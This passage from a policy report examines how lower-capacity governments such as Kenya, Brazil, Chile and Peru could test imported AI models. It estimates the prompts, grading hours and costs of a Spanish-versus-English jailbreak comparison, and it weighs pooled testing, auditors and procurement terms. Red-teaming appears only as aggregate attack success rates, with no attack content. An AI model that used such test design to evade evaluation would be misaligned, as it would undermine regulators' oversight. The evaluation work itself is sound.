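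| Rule-balancing | Keep flexibility through regional guidelines | The countries of ASEAN, in Southeast Asia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Reduce dependence and write their own rules | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific and Caribbean islands, some smaller Latin American economies |

The typology is a reasonable guide to diplomacy but a poor guide to which countries can test a model. Kenya is in a group with low to medium capability, yet it has taken part in the International Network's joint tests. Brazil is in the most capable group and has no safety institute. Whether someone in government has taken responsibility for testing evidently matters more than a country's data centres and investment.

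Kenya joined the Network at its founding meeting in San Francisco in 2024, where Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented it. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* describes Kenya as the only African member, and it still is. Britain's AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is often called the only member from the Global South, though Cai and Guan's definition would also include Singapore.

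Kenya's part in the joint tests shows how a country can contribute without much computing power. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the models and the other teams provided what Singapore lacked, including people who could judge answers in Kiswahili. Membership gives Kenya access to testing methods and colleagues, but no power over developers. Kenya's data protection rules can also make local testing harder. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to use a costly technique that leaves personal data on local devices, because simpler anonymisation would not have satisfied Kenyan law and the rules of neighbouring countries. Tests that use only invented prompts avoid this problem.

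**India** has a safety institute but isn't in the Network. The institute's budget of about US$2 million has to cover a country with 22 official languages. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the government's IndiaAI Mission, said in February 2026 that most benchmarks were mainly in English and that India lacked benchmarks for its own languages. India's problem is different from Kenya's. It has a large technology workforce, a domestic institute and the world's second-largest group of ChatGPT users, but it still has to build tests in its own languages.

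**Brazil** has the fastest-growing regulator of the four. Its data protection authority, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), had about 50 people in 2021 and could have more than 400 in 2026, according to *Cronologia* (Palhares and Villela, 2026). The ANPD counted 218 in September 2025, including contractors and interns. At the time, it was recruiting up to 213 temporary staff, and a new career track added 200 permanent specialist posts.

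These numbers don't show how many of the staff could test a language model. The ANPD's duties have grown along with its payroll, and it now enforces a 2025 law on protecting children online as well as the data protection law. According to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*, the ANPD became a full regulatory agency in September 2025, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026.

The government also wants the agency to lead on AI. In December 2025 it sent Congress a bill to create a national system of AI regulation, which IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) describes as led by the ANPD. The system is part of a general AI bill that was still in the lower house on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

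CEBRI, a foreign policy think tank in Rio de Janeiro, has separately proposed a technical body for Brazil, an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute that would advise and test rather than regulate. Keeping testing separate from regulation has some merit, since developers may share more with a body that can't fine them. But the institute has no statute or budget, and the ANPD would still need staff who could understand its findings.

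**Chile** has a stronger base for testing imported models than most of its neighbours. In February 2026 it led the launch of Latam-GPT, which Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes as the first open-source language model trained on Latin American data. People who can train a model have most of the skills needed to test one. But the supervisor proposed in Chile's AI bill doesn't exist yet, and the government wants to replace the bill.

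On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile's science ministry to promote responsible AI use in public administration, train civil servants and help local startups. The training could be useful, because officials who use a chatbot every day will notice more of its faults. But the partnership's three aims do not include independent testing, and a ministry that relies on a company for training may be reluctant to publish bad results about the company's products. Chile could reduce this risk by having a different body do the testing.

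As of December 2026, no Latin American government appears to run an AI safety institute, and none belongs to the Network. There also seem to be no public figures on how many people supervise AI at Peru's digital secretariat or at any other Spanish-speaking regulator in the region. It's therefore hard to tell whether these regulators lack staff or have staff they haven't assigned to testing.

### What a modest test would cost

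The Mexican Spanish experiment gives a useful starting point. Across its four models, the attack success rate was 27.8% in English and 22.6% in Spanish. Suppose a regulator wants to be able to detect a difference of that size in one model. By convention, evaluators accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and aim for 80% power, meaning that a real difference of this size would show up in four tests out of five. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of independent prompts is:

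Prompts per language = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula gives 7.85 × 0.376 ÷ 0.0027, or about 1,090 prompts per language, where 7.85 comes from the chosen error risk and power.

Grading is also labor-intensive. The nine Mexican raters each graded every Spanish answer, giving 26,136 ratings. At one minute each, that is about 436 hours of work, or nearly three months for one full-time employee. The English panel did the same amount of grading.

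Most regulators wouldn't need nine ratings per answer. Extra ratings give a better estimate of how harmful that answer is, but they don't test the model on anything new. For a fixed budget, an evaluator usually learns more about a model with fewer raters and more prompts. Three raters are enough to settle a disagreement by majority vote. A single rater is cheaper, but the results depend on one person's standards.

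Using the same requests in both languages saves more. If a model refuses a request in both English and Spanish, or answers it in both, that request tells the evaluator nothing about which language is safer. Only the requests with different outcomes count, and the number of pairs needed is roughly:

Pairs = 7.85 × share of requests with different outcomes ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 20% of requests had different outcomes in the two languages, the regulator would need about 580 pairs. The 20% figure is plausible but uncertain. If the outcomes were unrelated, about 38% would differ and pairing would not reduce the sample size needed. A pilot with 100 requests would give a rough estimate of the true share.

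An LLM judge can also reduce the amount of grading people have to do, if they check a random sample of its labels in each language. In the table, the judge is assumed to miss 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. All three designs have about the same statistical power.

| Design for one model | Answers that people grade, both languages | Hours with one rater | Hours with three raters |
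|---|---|---|---|
| 1,090 different prompts in each language | 2,180 | 36 | 109 |
| The same 580 requests in both languages | 1,160 | 19 | 58 |
| 2,500 prompts per language for an LLM judge, with people checking 610 | 1,220 | 20 | 61 |

Using the judge saves less labor than it seems to, because offsetting its errors takes more prompts, which someone has to prepare. If two people each spend five minutes checking every Spanish translation, 580 prompts take about 97 hours and 2,500 take about 417. The judge is a good choice when a large set of checked translations already exists. Otherwise, the paired design is cheaper. Its checking and three-person grading take about 155 hours, or US$3,100 at a notional US$20 an hour.

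Computing would add little to the cost of testing. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 models on 42 types of task, as an example of how expensive evaluation can be. HELM spent US$38,001 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones, or more than three months on eight GPUs. But it sent 17.4 million queries, so even if only a tenth went to commercial models, each of those cost about two cents. At that rate, the 1,160 answers in the paired test would cost about US$25. Newer models that reason at length before answering could cost ten times as much, but that would still be only about US$250.

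Testing an open model with a few hundred questions for a benefits chatbot should take less than a day. The most powerful GPU set-up that Dias prices on Google's cloud costs US$64,000 a month, or about US$2,100 a day. The interviewees' complaints about computing power are justified for benchmarks on HELM's scale, and probably for long tests of agents, but they are much less relevant to a test this small.

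The total leaves out the larger costs of designing the test, writing the code and defending the result if the developer disputes it. Free software such as the British institute's Inspect helps with the code. Models also change often, so tests have to be repeated. A regulator that tested four models four times a year would need about 930 hours of grading, roughly half of one person's working year, even if it reused its prompts.

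Safer models need larger tests. By the first formula, distinguishing an attack success rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 4,670 prompts per language. A regulator that only wants to know how often a chatbot fails in Spanish doesn't need a comparison with English. In that case, 400 prompts would measure a failure rate of 20% to within about four percentage points, and three raters could grade the answers in 20 hours.

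### Ways to manage without a full laboratory

The cheapest approach is to rely on other countries' results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* of 2024 says that members intend to share relevant findings and to spread the benefits of AI to countries at all stages of development. Relying on shared results is sensible for risks that vary little between countries, such as instructions for making a weapon, because a small regulator would add little by repeating the work. The approach is weak for everyday harms, because the Network hasn't tested in Spanish or Portuguese and buyers can't learn from its joint exercises which model did worse.

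Pooled testing suits Spanish unusually well because about twenty countries could share one core set of prompts, and each could add a few dozen about its own laws and frauds. If ten countries split the 155 hours in the paired example equally, each would contribute 15.5 hours of work. Developers would also find it harder to ignore ten governments with the same evidence. *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025) makes a broader case for countries in the region to work together on safety.

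The region has many agreements that could host such a project. At a ministerial summit in June 2026, governments adopted the Santo Domingo Declaration, with a roadmap for 2026 and 2027. The OECD (2026) lists its themes as governance, talent, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure, none of which is specifically about testing models. In November, Inversor Latam's *Se creará la Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial con apoyo regional* (2026) reported that Ibero-American countries had agreed to create an AI alliance. Such an alliance could link Latin American regulators with Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA.

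It is doubtful that any of this will lead to joint tests. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, considers binding regional agreements unlikely in Latin America because of political uncertainty, fragmented institutions, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology firms. It finds more promise in training, incident reporting and shared lists of risks, which don't require countries to exchange sensitive details. A shared set of Spanish test prompts about everyday harms would be nearly as easy to arrange. Three or four willing regulators could start one without a treaty, and others could use the results.

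Outside auditors can start sooner than a regulator can build its own testing team. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations deploying AI with 16 specialist testing firms from nine places. One firm, based in Canada and Sweden, worked with a Taiwanese company to adapt international tests of recruitment software to Southeast Asian requirements. A Peruvian ministry could hire such a firm for one project without having to keep a team afterwards.

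An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please the developer, and a ministry with no technical staff can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. There are also few local audit firms. One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies in the Global South that commission audits mostly have international clients and do so because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Strict accreditation would help buyers identify competent auditors, but it could exclude local ones who know the country well and lack internationally recognised credentials.

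Public contracts can make the supplier pay for some of the testing. A useful clause would name the exact model and require test results, with transcripts, in the languages that clients use. It would also let the agency run and publish its own tests, and require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. Cai and Guan recommend terms that prevent lock-in, which matter here because a ministry that can't switch suppliers can do little about a bad result. At the February event, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that companies face no penalty for unsafe AI, but losing a government contract would be one.

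Contract terms need no new law, and they are less likely to start a trade dispute than a duty on every foreign developer. However, they cover only what the state buys, and a small agency may have to accept a large company's standard terms. A supplier that runs its own tests can also choose easy ones, so the agency should write at least some of the prompts itself and keep them secret until the test.

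Universities have the native speakers and often the technical staff to test models. University teams ran the red-teaming sessions in Spanish and Basque and built MiJaBench. Academics can also publish results that a ministry might prefer not to release. But they work to their own timetables, and a model may be off the market by the time a paper on it appears. Dias says that academic and civil society testers in developing countries have limited access to public funding. A standing contract for quarterly tests would suit a regulator better than a series of research grants.

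International support for universities is growing. Kenya's Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT, 2026) reports that it is a founding member of a UN-supported AI training network that began in Geneva in July 2026. Training more people will help a regulator only if it can pay enough to keep them.

### The Global South network

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI combines several of these approaches. Its founders, who launched it on 20 February 2026 at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, include Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group; the centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, an Indian technical university; and ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute that studies technology and society. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society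 groups could fill part of the gap.

The network announced five projects for its first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, procurement guidance, evaluation methods, and tests of AI tools for health workers. The procurement guidance may be the most useful to a small regulator, because a ministry could copy a template contract clause in an afternoon but would need staff to run a benchmark.

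The network's members can test what is publicly available, but they have no authority to demand access or order changes. They may also come to depend on the companies they assess, since Microsoft took part in the launch and offered infrastructure and data. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, was also concerned that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and through the UN. If each writes its own multilingual benchmark, a regulator will have several small benchmarks whose results it can't compare. Ravindran asked the networks to coordinate and concentrate on problems that need cross-border cooperation.

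### Frontier models or local deployments

People disagree about what a regulator with three technical staff should do first. Some want importing countries to test frontier models, the most capable ones, directly. A single model may underlie hundreds of local products, so finding one flaw could protect the users of all of them. An attacker can write in any language, so a weakness in Spanish or Quechua also endangers other countries. And since the richer institutes have so far left Spanish out of their joint tests, a Latin American team could find problems they would miss.

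Others would start by testing the systems that local institutions already use. The British institute has about nine times Brazil's budget and will test frontier models whatever Brazil does, but it will not check a benefits chatbot in Lima. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and argue that concern about human extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. Dias also favours starting with the uses that affect people most. Where technical tests are too difficult, the brief suggests at least checking how organisations manage their AI.

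For a country like Peru, the case for testing local deployments is stronger than the case for testing frontier models, because the state already has access to a ministry's chatbot and authority over it. Its officials couldn't do much of the frontier testing anyway, since the prompts about weapons are confidential. If a ministry's chatbot runs on a leading American model, testing it in Spanish also produces evidence about that model, which the regulator can send to the developer or publish.

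Brazil could reasonably do both. If the ANPD reaches 400 staff, it could assign four or five of them to run Portuguese versions of the Network's tests and keep the rest for domestic work. Neither country should look only at local deployments, though, because that would leave out consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Grok.
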